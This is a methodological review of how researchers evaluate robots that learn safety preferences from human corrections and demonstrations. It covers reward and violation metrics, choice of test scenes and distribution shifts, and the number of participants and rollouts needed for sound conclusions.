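The FLEX study combines an assigned preference with participants' ratings. After each typed correction, FLEX can make three edits to the robot's list of features, in this order: add a missing feature, generalize one that is too narrow, and mask any that don't matter. To add a feature, the language model also writes the code that calculates it. Masking comes last because a new feature may need to be generalized, and FLEX should choose what to mask from the final versions.

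Because the researchers had defined the correct reward function, they could calculate how good each movement was:

normalized reward = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* compares FLEX with three alternatives in a simple simulated kitchen and a landscape with dangerous terrain. The best possible movement scores 1 and the worst scores 0. When the robot only needed to widen an existing feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and the others scored between 0.59 and 0.72. When the robot needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 and the others between 0.69 and 0.83.

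A normalized reward is easier to compare across scenes than a rating, but it doesn't count violations. It adds up everything that matters along the whole path, so a score of 0.95 could come from a robot that stayed a little too close to the laptop throughout, or from one that briefly carried the coffee over it.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience with robots, took part in the user study. Each used FLEX and two rival methods, one that could only add features and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them. The robot's three tasks were to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from flammable objects, and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. Each participant used each method for a different task, and the researchers balanced the order and the pairings of methods with tasks across participants.

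Every task took place in simulation and had five stages, and the objects changed between stages. At each stage, the participant watched the robot's current movement and a goal movement that satisfied the assigned preference, then typed a correction to bring the current movement closer to the goal. After each task, she rated the method on seven-point scales.

FLEX received the highest average rating on all five scales. It scored significantly higher than the method that only added features on task performance, understanding what the user meant and avoiding unintended changes. It also scored significantly higher than the method that only removed features on understanding what the user meant. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to use or how collaborative they seemed.

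The researchers also used a real arm separately, without the participants. They combined the participants' typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on the arm, learned a reward function from both, and calculated its normalized reward. FLEX had learned the assigned preference by the end of the sequence, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. This shows that FLEX can cope with the way people actually phrase corrections, but the study did not test how people would teach or respond to the physical arm.

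When researchers assign the preference, they can detect errors that participants can't see. In the fourth stage of the coffee task, a phone overlaps with the laptop. A robot that has learned to avoid only the laptop still avoids both, so a participant has little to correct and could reasonably rate the robot highly. In the fifth stage, the laptop is gone and the same robot doesn't avoid the phone. Because the researchers knew the correct rule, they could test what the robot had learned by the fourth stage on the fifth-stage scene, without waiting for someone to notice the mistake.

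However, this design can't show whether people's own preferences carry over. The participants described the researchers' rule, with a correct movement to guide them. The rules were also so widely held that the language model could probably have guessed them. The scene description listed each object's properties, such as "electronic" for both the laptop and the phone, and the instructions limited the model to generalizing with those properties. A teacher who wanted coffee kept away from anything she had borrowed could not have taught that rule unless someone had already labelled those objects as borrowed.

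The language model was GPT-4o, an old model from 2024. It made mistakes in 4 to 9 percent of cases in separate tests of the three edits, and a current model might make fewer. A better model might also understand an unusual preference more quickly once the teacher explains it, but repeating the study would not test this because the participants had no unusual preferences to explain.

### Scoring people's own preferences

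In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), twelve people taught their own preferences to a robot carrying kitchen utensils. They taught it how far to stay from a person depending on how sharp the utensil was, and how far to stay from a stove depending on how hot the stove was. For each preference, they answered 100 questions that showed two situations and asked in which one the robot kept a more appropriate distance. They could also answer "no difference".

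Only the participants could judge whether the robot had learned their preferences correctly, so the researchers showed each of them four versions of the result without saying which was which. One version was untaught, and the others had learned from the participant's first 25, first 50 or all 100 answers. Participants rated every taught version significantly higher than the untaught one. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off.

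Unlike the SECURE user study, this one included an untaught version and concealed which version was which, so it is good evidence that people can teach a robot what they want and recognize the result. But participants judged the versions on a screen rather than by watching a robot at work. The situations also involved the same utensils and stove that participants had been asked about, so the study did not test new objects.

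It also shows how much an assigned preference can leave out. Six of the twelve participants wanted roughly the same relationship between sharpness and distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. If Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had assigned the most common preference to everyone, they would have learned little about how well the method served about half of the participants.

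A separate experiment with simulated people did use known right answers, and it revealed a problem that ratings might have missed. The robot sometimes failed to learn that distance from the stove stops mattering when the stove is off. This kind of error makes a robot take unnecessary detours. It did not show up in the user study, where the stove and utensils had only a few possible levels of heat and sharpness.

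A person's own demonstrations can also serve as the standard. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) studies robots that people steer remotely with a control that pushes back when a movement is unsafe. Users demonstrate how they want it to intervene, and the system adjusts a control barrier function to match. Zhang and Tron then measure the mismatch between the forces the user demonstrated and those the system produces, which requires neither an assigned preference nor a rating. To test generalization, though, researchers would have to measure the mismatch in situations where the user's demonstrations had not already shaped the system.

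Sometimes the user's approval isn't enough to establish that a robot's behaviour is safe. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system for people with paralysis that turns comments such as "that scared me" into a readable set of if-then rules. Ten users compared the effort of teaching this way with that of conventional methods, and the researchers separately checked that the resulting behaviour was clinically valid and safe. Both checks are necessary because a method that is easy to use could still produce a rule that puts the user at risk.

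Researchers can also ask people other than the teacher to score the robot, as some have done in coactive learning, where a person repeatedly improves on the robot's suggestions. For a safety preference, these scores help show whether a bystander would also feel safe, but not whether the robot learned what the teacher wanted, because the bystander may want something else.

### Counting violations

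A violation count doesn't depend on anyone's mood or attention, but someone has to decide what counts as a violation. Thumm and colleagues give the example of a user who doesn't want the tip of a screwdriver to hit her. The robot could use a strict controller that stops the arm before any contact, but let the tip point at her for most of the handover. Or it could use a more permissive controller and keep the tip pointing away from her throughout. The first option counts as perfectly safe if a violation means contact, but produces a violation in every handover if it means pointing the tip at a person.

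*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a specific safety condition for each of 97 simulated tasks. In 27 tasks, the robot has to deal with a hazard before it moves the object. For example, a bottle may be standing on the coffee can the robot is supposed to pick up. In 40, the danger arises along the way, for example when the robot carries a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. In the other 30, the danger is in how the robot leaves things, for example if it puts a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf. All 97 tasks can be completed safely.

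For each rollout, the benchmark records whether the robot succeeded and whether it violated the safety condition. If S is 1 for a success and V is 1 for a violation, the main measures are:

- success rate: the average of S
- violation rate: the average of V
- safe success rate: the average of S × (1 − V)
- unsafe success rate: the average of S × V

Luo and colleagues tested four pretrained robot policies. Under the ordinary instructions, the policies succeeded in 33.7 percent of rollouts and violated the safety condition in 69.7 percent. Out of every 100 rollouts, about 10 succeeded safely, 24 succeeded unsafely, 46 failed and violated the safety condition, and about 20 failed without violating it. Of the successful rollouts, 71 percent were unsafe.

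The researchers also added safety information to the instructions. One version contained a general reminder to be safe, and another described the specific hazard.

| Tasks | Instruction | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 | Task only | 33.7% | 9.8% | 23.9% | 69.7% |
| All 97 | General reminder | 33.7% | 10.1% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| All 97 | Specific hazard | 22.0% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 71.6% |
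| Hazard in the final state | Task only | 35.2% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 52.1% |
| Hazard in the final state | Specific hazard | 25.8% | 4.3% | 21.4% | 45.7% |

The last two rows show why a violation rate can be misleading. Describing the hazard reduced violations from 52.1 to 45.7 percent, but safe successes also fell, from 5.6 to 4.3 percent, because the robots completed fewer tasks. If a robot never reaches the shelf, it has no chance to leave a bottle on the edge. Similarly, the policy GR00T had the lowest violation rate on these tasks, at 39.3 percent, but also the lowest success rate in the whole benchmark, at 10.6 percent, with 2.2 percent safe successes.

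The safe success rate alone does not measure how often a robot causes harm. A robot with a rate of 10 percent might do no harm in the other 90 percent of rollouts, or it might knock something over in every one. Researchers need to report success, safe success and violations together, because any two of them leave out something that matters.

Luo and colleagues found that a policy can receive a correct and specific safety instruction and still not behave more safely. They didn't test few-shot teaching, but a sentence that describes a hazard resembles a spoken lesson. Their results don't show that spoken lessons are useless, because these policies were not designed to learn from them.

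In SECURE's knife test, the method without a barrier had a success rate of 80 percent but a safe success rate of zero, because every episode was dangerous. With the barrier, both rates were 90 percent. In one SECURE simulation, a car had to reach a target without hitting other cars. When Yang and colleagues trained the barrier on four safe states for every near-dangerous one, it classified every dangerous state as safe. The collision rate rose from 3 to 74 percent, but the success rate fell only from 53 to 50 percent. At least 23 percent of the runs must have included both a collision and a success, since the two rates add up to more than 100 percent.

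SafeStage scores rollouts automatically, using simulator information that the robot does not have. A contact counts only if its force exceeds 0.1 newtons and it lasts for several frames. After each success, the simulation continues for five seconds in case something slides or falls. Luo and colleagues compared the results with human judgements of 240 videos. People agreed with 96 percent of the system's unsafe labels, and the system caught 99 percent of the rollouts that people considered unsafe. The human judgements are imperfect, because a video may not show a brief contact or a narrow gap.

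Those thresholds are the same for everyone, which is reasonable for a falling bottle but not for a personal safety preference. To count violations of what people taught, researchers would need to ask each teacher for her limit before she sees the test. Otherwise, a teacher who watches the robot carry coffee safely past a tablet at 20 centimetres may decide that this was the distance she had wanted.

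## How test objects and scenes are chosen

How informative a score is depends on the test cases. If the coffee robot moved past the same laptop twenty times without a violation, its teacher still wouldn't know what it does near a tablet. The table below orders distribution shifts by what differs between teaching and testing.

| What changes after teaching | Example on the coffee desk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The same cup, laptop and route |
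| The start, the goal or the position of an object | The laptop stands at the other end of the desk |
| One object, for another of the same kind | A tablet replaces the laptop |
| The surroundings | The cup and laptop are on a crowded kitchen counter |
| Object and surroundings together | A tablet is on the kitchen counter |
| The kind of hazard | A watercolour painting replaces the laptop |

The last row is a fair test only for teachers whose rule covers water damage. A painting doesn't look like a laptop or run on electricity, so it isn't a hazard under a rule based on either of those features.

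Most of the user studies described so far belong in the top two rows. The SECURE study kept the same cup and task while people moved their arms, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the same utensils and stove they had asked about. The FLEX study reaches the third row because a phone replaced the laptop, but participants kept typing corrections at every stage.

### New targets behind the same gate

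Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, had people teach robots to avoid obstacles whose positions the robots did not know. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. Each plan τ has to satisfy a safety constraint made of weighted features:

g(τ) = Φ₀(τ) + θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … ≤ 0

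The robot starts with a wide range of possible weights and plans with a set from the middle of that range. When a person corrects it, for example by pressing a key for "down", it discards every set of weights under which moving down would have made the plan worse. It then plans with a set from the middle of what remains. Only the direction of a correction matters, so pushing too hard doesn't affect the result. Because each correction removes a substantial part of the range, Xie and colleagues can prove an upper limit on the number of corrections needed. The method can also detect when no weighting of its listed features fits what the person wants.

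Fifteen people from Arizona State University played two computer games, ten trials of each. In one, a drone had to fly through a narrow gate to a target behind it. In the other, a robot arm had to reach through a slot. A drone trial succeeded once the drone had reached its targets six times in a row without a collision. In both games, a trial failed if the participant gave up or needed more than 25 corrections. Participants succeeded in 134 of 150 trials (89.3 percent) in each game. Successful trials took an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm.

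The drone game varied the target, showing one of three at random after each restart. All three were higher than the gate, so the drone kept heading for the top edge and people kept correcting it downwards. When Xie and colleagues mapped the average learned constraint, it matched the gate only along the top. They expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate, and they recommend more varied targets during teaching.

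The 89.3 percent result is good evidence that people can teach this constraint with a keyboard, but weak evidence of generalization. Participants gave their corrections with the same three targets that determined whether the trial succeeded. The drone's features also describe fixed places in the plane of the gate, so if someone moved the gate, the drone would keep avoiding the old location.

The same fifteen people then taught a real arm to pour water from a watering pot into a sink as the arm moved past. They corrected the arm by pushing it, and the nozzle stayed sealed until they were satisfied. Each person completed five trials, with up to 15 corrections per trial. Of the 75 trials, 63 (84.0 percent) succeeded, with an average of 6.88 corrections per successful trial. Xie and colleagues suggest that some people corrected the real arm too cautiously because they had never handled one.

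Xie and colleagues list a single starting position and a single target for the pouring task, which puts it in the top row of the table. They chose the task because spilling a corrosive or toxic liquid would be dangerous. However, they counted a trial as a success if more than 50 grams of water ended up in the sink, so an arm that poured 60 grams into the sink and some onto the floor would have passed.

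### Learning from slightly better movements

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied coactive learning to robot arms, using 16 grocery-checkout tasks. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added 35 household tasks and tested changes of object and surroundings separately. The robot proposes several movements, ranked by score, and the person either accepts the top one or supplies a better one, which doesn't have to be the best possible. To supply a better one, the person can click on a lower-ranked movement, move one point of the path by guiding the arm, or drag that point in a simulator.

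If y is the robot's top movement and ȳ is the person's improvement, the robot updates its weights w by adding the difference between their features:

w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

Some of these features concern the object in the robot's hand and the objects it passes. Each object has labels such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, and the robot learns separate weights for every pair of labels. Suppose all weights start at zero and the robot proposes to carry hot coffee over a laptop, which lies below the cup at two points on the path. The teacher clicks on a movement that goes around the laptop. For the feature "object lies below", the teacher's count minus the robot's is 0 − 2 = −2. Coffee is hot and liquid, and a laptop is fragile and electronic, so four weights fall to −2: hot–fragile, hot–electronic, liquid–fragile and liquid–electronic.

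| Next movement | Pairs of labels that match | Score for each point above the object |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee over a tablet | 4 | −8 |
| Water over a tablet | 2 | −4 |
| Coffee over a glass vase | 2 | −4 |
| Coffee over a book | 0 | 0 |

After one correction, the robot penalizes passing over the tablet but not the book, as the electronics teacher wants. It also penalizes passing over the vase, which she may not mind. Further corrections could separate fragile objects from electronic ones. Jain and colleagues gave the robot these labels, much as the FLEX researchers did, so it does not have to work out that a tablet is electronic.

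Jain and colleagues prove that the method limits the robot's average shortfall from the best movement. If each improvement closes, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposed movement and the best one, the limit after T rounds is proportional to 1/(α√T). The limit is therefore five times as high for a teacher who closes a fifth of the gap each time as for one who always supplies the best movement. Because the limit applies to the average over all rounds, it doesn't rule out a dangerous first attempt with a new object.

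### Scoring a ranking

To test the robot's rankings, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 1,300 grocery and 2,100 household movements from 1 to 5. They then calculated the normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines. It gives the most weight to whatever is ranked first. If lᵢ is the expert's rating of the movement in position i, then for the top k positions:

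DCG@k = l₁/log₂(2) + l₂/log₂(3) + … + l_k/log₂(k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / DCG@k of the best possible ranking

Suppose experts rate three movements 5, 3 and 1, and the robot ranks the one rated 3 first and the one rated 5 second. Its DCG@3 is 3 + 5/1.58 + 1/2 = 6.65. The correct order would give 5 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 7.39, so the robot's nDCG@3 is 0.90. Even the reverse of the correct order would score 0.73. But nDCG@1 depends only on the movement in first place, so it is 3/5 = 0.60 for the robot's order and 0.20 for the reverse.

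Jain and colleagues point out that nDCG@1 is the more relevant figure for a robot that carries out its top choice without supervision. Neither version of nDCG counts violations, because both compare the robot's choice with the best available candidates. If every candidate passes too close to a person and the best has a rating of 2, the robot still gets a perfect score for putting it first.

### New objects, new surroundings and both

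Jain and colleagues ran three kinds of generalization test. In the first, only the object in the robot's hand changed, for example from a bowl to a cup or from an egg carton to tomatoes. In the second, only the surroundings changed. This could mean rearranged objects or just a new starting point, so some of these tests belong in the second row of the table of shifts. In the third, both the object and the surroundings changed.

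In all three cases, a robot that had already received feedback on other tasks started with a higher nDCG@3 than one that had received none, which is the evidence of generalization. Generalizing was harder when both the object and the surroundings changed than when only one of them did. Both robots improved as they received feedback on the new task, and they ended up level. The earlier feedback therefore made no lasting difference, and the final scores show how well the robots learned the test task.

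The same caution applies to the study's most impressive averages, which cover 20 rounds of feedback on the tasks being scored. Starting from scratch, coactive learning had an average nDCG@1 of 0.89 on grocery tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, compared with 0.57 and 0.44 for a planner with hand-coded preferences. For comparison, the researchers also trained a ranking model directly on the experts' ratings. On new tasks, that model did better than coactive learning at first, and coactive learning needed about five rounds of feedback to overtake it.

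These tests used experts' ratings as the standard. Separately, Jain and colleagues ran a user study with seven undergraduates. Five taught a Baxter robot grocery tasks, and two taught a PR2 robot household tasks. Each person gave feedback on ten tasks, continuing with each until satisfied with the robot's top-ranked movement. On Baxter, a task took about 5.5 minutes, three clicks on better movements and two corrections by hand. Participants then rated the movements they had taught (the self score) and those taught by others (the cross score) from 1 to 5.

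| Robot | Person | Self score | Cross score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter | 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Baxter | 2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Baxter | 3 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Baxter | 4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Baxter | 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| PR2 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| PR2 | 2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 between self and cross scores on Baxter, and conclude that preferences varied only marginally. That figure matches the average absolute difference. Two of the five participants preferred what others had taught, so the average self score was only 0.24 higher than the average cross score (3.80 against 3.56). This is little evidence that the robot learned individual preferences. It could mean that the participants wanted much the same thing, or that the robot failed to learn how their preferences differed.

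Jain and colleagues tested generalization with expert ratings rather than the users' own judgements. Their user study can't fill this gap, because participants scored the robot only after correcting it on every task until they were satisfied, so nobody rated its first attempt at a new task. The number of corrections is also a weak measure of transfer, because people made more corrections by hand when the task was harder.

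### First attempts in a changed scene

Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, did ask people to rate first attempts, but with a smaller shift. At Delft University of Technology, 14 people taught a robot arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. None had used the system before, and six had some experience with such arms. The three scenes differed in the positions of the start, goal and obstacle. The obstacle was always the same bag of tomatoes, so these tests belong in the second row.

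The person guides the arm through a whole movement, and the robot updates its weights in nearly the same way as in coactive learning:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(person's movement) − Φ(robot's movement))

α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The path features are height above the table, distance from the obstacle, and which side of it the arm passes on. Separate weights describe the preferred speed near the obstacle and away from it. The robot plans the path before the speed, so a person can demonstrate a route without having to get the timing right.

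In one experiment, participants chose their own preferences after the researchers had explained what the robot could learn. They taught it a path and a speed in the first scene, then watched it in all three scenes. They rated its first attempts highly in every scene, and most were satisfied with how it behaved in the new scenes without any further demonstrations. Ratings of first attempts are better evidence of transfer than ratings given after several rounds of correction. However, the participants never saw an untaught robot, which would already have avoided collisions, taken a short path and moved slowly. Some people might have been satisfied with that.

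A further experiment tested accuracy with assigned preferences for passing on the near side of the obstacle, staying far from it and keeping high above the table. Each participant demonstrated the movement four times in every scene, but the robot learned from only one, which was scene 1 for half the participants and scene 3 for the others. The researchers then compared the robot's path with the average of the participant's demonstrations.

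| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from start to goal | 1.08 m | 0.74 m | 0.88 m |
| Average error, as a share of that distance | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Average error in centimetres | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Avaei and colleagues conclude that the method does somewhat worse in the shorter scenes, but multiplying the shares by the distances gives the same error in all three scenes. The equal errors are encouraging because only scene 2 was new to the robot for every participant, while the averages for the other two include people who had taught in those scenes. But an error of 15 centimetres is large near an obstacle only about 12 centimetres wide, and readers can't tell from an average error whether the arm was too close or unnecessarily far away.

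In each scene, participants also rated the robot's path alongside two decoy paths that each broke one of the three assigned preferences. They rated the robot's path clearly higher, which shows that they could recognize the preferences and that the robot followed them better than the decoys did. In a separate comparison without participants, the researchers gave one demonstration and then moved the start, goal or obstacle in nine ways. The robot passed the obstacle on the demonstrated side each time.

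In *Learning Human Preferences for Motion Planning in Robotic Manipulation*, the master's thesis behind the study, Avaei (2021) identifies two limits. First, a strong preference for staying close to the obstacle can outweigh the penalty for a brief collision. One collision happened during the first experiment, and the participant fixed it with one more demonstration. Second, the features need retuning for larger obstacles. A bigger bag of tomatoes would have moved the test only one row down the table of shifts, but the method was not designed for larger obstacles.

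### Changing one thing at a time

When a test changes several things at once, researchers can't tell which change caused a failure. Two simulation benchmarks from 2026 avoid this problem by varying one factor at a time. In both, the researchers write the safety rules and motion-planning software produces most or all of the demonstrations, so there are no human teachers with preferences of their own. The benchmarks are still useful examples of how to build a test set.

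Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, start from 200 household tasks, such as taking a cup from a crowded table without toppling anything, or putting a lid on a container before moving it. They make four variants of each:

- Target: the main object has a new colour but the same shape and weight.
- Wording: the instruction uses different verbs and prepositions.
- Location: the objects are elsewhere on the table, within the robot's reach.
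- Surroundings: the same table is in a different room.

The goal and the safety rule stay the same, so a change in the results is due to the factor that changed. Together with the original tasks, the changed versions make 1,000 test scenarios. Peng and colleagues took pretrained policies that act on camera images and a written instruction, trained them further on safe demonstrations, and tested them on these scenarios. New colours and new rooms lowered one policy's rate of safe success the most, while rewording the instruction cut another's to almost zero. A study of few-shot teaching that tests only one kind of shift could therefore make one method look better than another simply because the shift avoids the first method's weak point.

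Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, built 75 tasks at three levels of difficulty and kept the hardest level out of the training data. In a separate experiment, they took tasks from the easiest level, in which a robot has to avoid clutter on a table, and changed one factor at a time. These are the results for a policy called π0.5:

| What changed | Success without violations | Runs ended by a collision |
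|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| Scene | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Unseen objects | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Camera viewpoint | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Robot's starting state | 60.3% | 4.7% |
| Layout of the objects | 56.3% | 6.3% |

Rearranging the objects more than doubled the collision rate, while introducing unseen objects barely affected it. The percentages are consistent with 300 runs per condition, with 8 collisions when nothing changed, 10 with unseen objects and 19 with a new layout. The difference between 8 and 10 is too small to interpret. The results are a reason not to read the table of shifts as a scale of difficulty. A researcher who assumes new positions are easier and tests only new objects could miss the more dangerous change.

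Cui and colleagues also removed all the obstacles. In the example they show, the policy then took a direct path instead of repeating the detours in its training data, which suggests it had not just memorized them.

The unchanged tasks in the table also show that a policy can avoid collisions by failing the task. About 39 percent of the runs on these tasks ended with neither a success nor a collision. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues found failed runs in which the robot halted, moved back and forth until time ran out, or got stuck in an awkward position.

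Peng and colleagues record whether the robot ever touches an object that matters for the task, because a robot that does little can look safe. Before further training, π0.5 had almost no successes but broke the safety rule in only 22 percent of runs. It touched a relevant object in just 41 percent of runs, and it broke the rule in 54 percent of those. After training on safe demonstrations, it touched a relevant object in 84 percent of runs and broke the rule in 21 percent of those.

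For another policy, π0, the overall violation rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 percent after training, although violations became less frequent among the runs in which it touched something. It had started doing the task, so it had more opportunities to do harm. A change in how often the robot attempts the task could also affect the violation rate when a test moves further from the teaching set. If a new room confuses the coffee robot so much that it never picks up the cup, its violation rate will fall. A study that compares violation rates across shifts therefore needs to report how often the robot attempted the task under each shift.

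### Who picks the test cases, and when

The researchers chose the test cases in all of these studies. When they chose them matters because a researcher who has watched the robot can unintentionally favour objects that it handles well. Peng and colleagues limited this risk by fixing all 1,000 scenarios and generating the variants with set procedures. If a variant would have started in an unsafe state, they replaced it with another of the same type, which kept awkward cases in the test set. Cui and colleagues likewise recorded the starting conditions for their tests in advance.

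In the Delft experiments, everyone worked with the same three scenes, so the choice of scenes could not depend on how a particular person taught. But the researchers also designed the features, which describe exactly what differed between the scenes. Fixing the test cases early offers less protection if the engineers have already used them to adjust the method. Avaei and colleagues had to tune several settings by hand, including the learning rate. Any method tuned this way needs to be tested on scenes that were not used for tuning.

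A test set fixed in advance can still leave part of a rule untested. In the drone game, Xie and colleagues chose the three targets before seeing the drone fly, but all of them were above the gate. To choose a better set, they would have had to start from the rule, which was to avoid the whole frame, and place targets that brought the drone close to each edge. On the coffee desk, the equivalent is to include both objects the teacher's rule covers, such as a tablet and a phone, and lookalikes it doesn't cover, such as the book.

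Whether an object counts as a hazard depends on the teacher, so researchers who label a test object such as a book themselves will score some teachers' robots wrongly. Before the first lesson, they could fix the list of test objects and ask each teacher to sort it into hazardous and harmless. The second Delft experiment came closest to this, since participants demonstrated what they wanted in every scene before they rated the robot's paths there. But they were following assigned preferences, and they had already watched the robot in the same scenes during the first experiment.

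Teachers could also bring their own objects, which would expose the robot to things its designers had not thought of. But a teacher who has just given three lessons about a laptop may well bring another laptop. If teachers choose their objects before they know which ones they will teach with, and researchers then pick the teaching objects at random, neither group can match the test to the lesson.

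## How many people, trials and objects are enough

Suppose a study reports that people can teach a robot arm to keep coffee away from electronics, and that the lesson carries over to new devices. That claim depends on three sample sizes, and a large one doesn't make up for a small one. The number of participants limits what readers can conclude about other teachers, the number of rollouts limits how sure they can be that violations are rare, and the number of test objects limits what they can conclude about untested devices.

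*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared guiding a robot arm by hand with steering it through a virtual-reality controller or a joystick-like device. Twelve university students tried all three methods and rated them, but every policy tested was trained on demonstrations from the same person, who recorded 100 with each method for each of three tasks. The finding that hand guidance produced the best policies in two of the three tasks therefore depends on one person's demonstrations. Each policy had 20 test runs, 10 of them outside the training conditions. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

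### How many people

In many studies, each participant judges two robots, such as one that was taught and one that wasn't, and researchers compare that person's two scores. The effect size d is the average difference between the scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much the difference varies from person to person. If people rate the taught robot 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation is 2 points, d is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

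Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false positive when there is no effect. For a paired comparison like this one, they need roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.85 / d²

people, where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent target. For d = 0.5 this gives 31.4. The exact answer is 34, because the researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from the same small group. With 12 people, the smallest effect they can detect with 80 percent power is about d = 0.9, or 1.8 rating points in the example. If the true difference is 1 point, a study with 12 people will miss it about two times in three.

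With 12 people, a result is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least 0.64. A study of this size that detects a true effect of 0.5 will therefore overestimate it.

In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), 16 people taught a robot arm to move a carton from a storage box to a supermarket shelf, either in one continuous demonstration or step by step. The table compares this group with those in other recent teaching studies. The last column shows what a paired comparison with each study's number of participants could detect, whether or not the study relied on one.

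| Study | Year | Participants | Smallest d detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanc and colleagues | 2026 | 8 | 1.16 |
| Li and colleagues | 2025 | 12 | 0.89 |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 2025 | 12 | 0.89 |
| FLEX user study | 2026 | 12 | 0.89 |
| Ajanović and colleagues | 2025 | 16 | 0.75 |

Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, so only the group of 16 would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting one. Related research has used larger groups. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) had 32 people work with robots that sometimes misunderstood them, which is almost enough people to detect a medium effect in paired comparisons. However, those participants gave instructions for the task at hand and did not teach the robots a lasting rule.

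Small groups also make it hard to interpret a split between participants. In the supermarket study, ten people got better results by teaching step by step, five did better with one continuous demonstration, and one did equally well with both. Ajanović and colleagues describe this as better performance in most cases, but a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good. Success rates were 65.5 percent for teaching in steps and 51.1 percent for the continuous method, while a score based on the number of attempts people needed showed no significant difference (p = 0.98). The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the methods are equally good, and the researchers call for larger and more diverse groups.

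Text2Interaction reports that 12 of 18 people preferred the handover based on their own instruction. By the same calculation, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four if everyone chose at random, so the result is weak evidence of a preference.

Researchers can use a power analysis to check before a study starts whether their group is large enough, but few report doing so. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) found 68 papers with experiments on human participants in the proceedings of two conferences from 2019 and 2020. Five reported a power analysis, and only three of those used it to work out how many people they needed.

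Bartlett and colleagues also show why paired comparisons are attractive. In their example, detecting an effect of d = 0.46 takes 152 people if each person experiences one of two conditions, but only 40 if everyone experiences both. The saving depends on how closely each person's two scores are related. For paired scores with correlation r, the effect size becomes

d(paired) = d / √(2(1 − r))

so the figure of 40 assumes a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, about 17 people would be enough. With a correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need about 60.

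### How many clean rollouts

If a robot violates its teacher's preference in a fraction p of its rollouts, the probability that n independent rollouts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.26 and n = 10, that probability is 5 percent. Ten clean rollouts rule out violation rates above 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. SECURE's ten knife episodes can't establish more than this about how often that robot would be dangerous. In general, n clean rollouts leave violation rates of up to about 3/n possible at the same confidence level.

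| Clean rollouts, with no violations | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 1 percent violation rate may be too high. A robot that carries ten cups of coffee a day and violates the preference once in a hundred trips will do so about three times a month. If one violation occurs during testing, the researchers need about 470 rollouts instead of 300 to support the same 1 percent limit. They also have to fix the number of rollouts beforehand, because a researcher who keeps testing until there is a long run without violations will eventually see such a run.

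Researchers comparing a taught robot with an untaught one need about 280 rollouts with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the lesson reduced violations from 5 percent to 1 percent.

Measuring distances helps because it shows the safety margin, which a count of zero violations does not. Suppose a teacher wants the cup to stay at least 20 centimetres from the tablet. If the closest approach in ten rollouts averages 30 centimetres and rarely varies by more than 2, the robot is unlikely to cross the limit through ordinary variation. But these measurements reveal little about failures with a different cause. If the camera fails to recognize the tablet once in fifty rollouts, the distances from ten normal approaches will probably not reveal the problem.

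Researchers can easily run 300 rollouts in simulation, but the limit applies only to the range of conditions they simulate. If every rollout starts from the same position and the robot always makes the same movement, 300 rollouts provide no more information than one.

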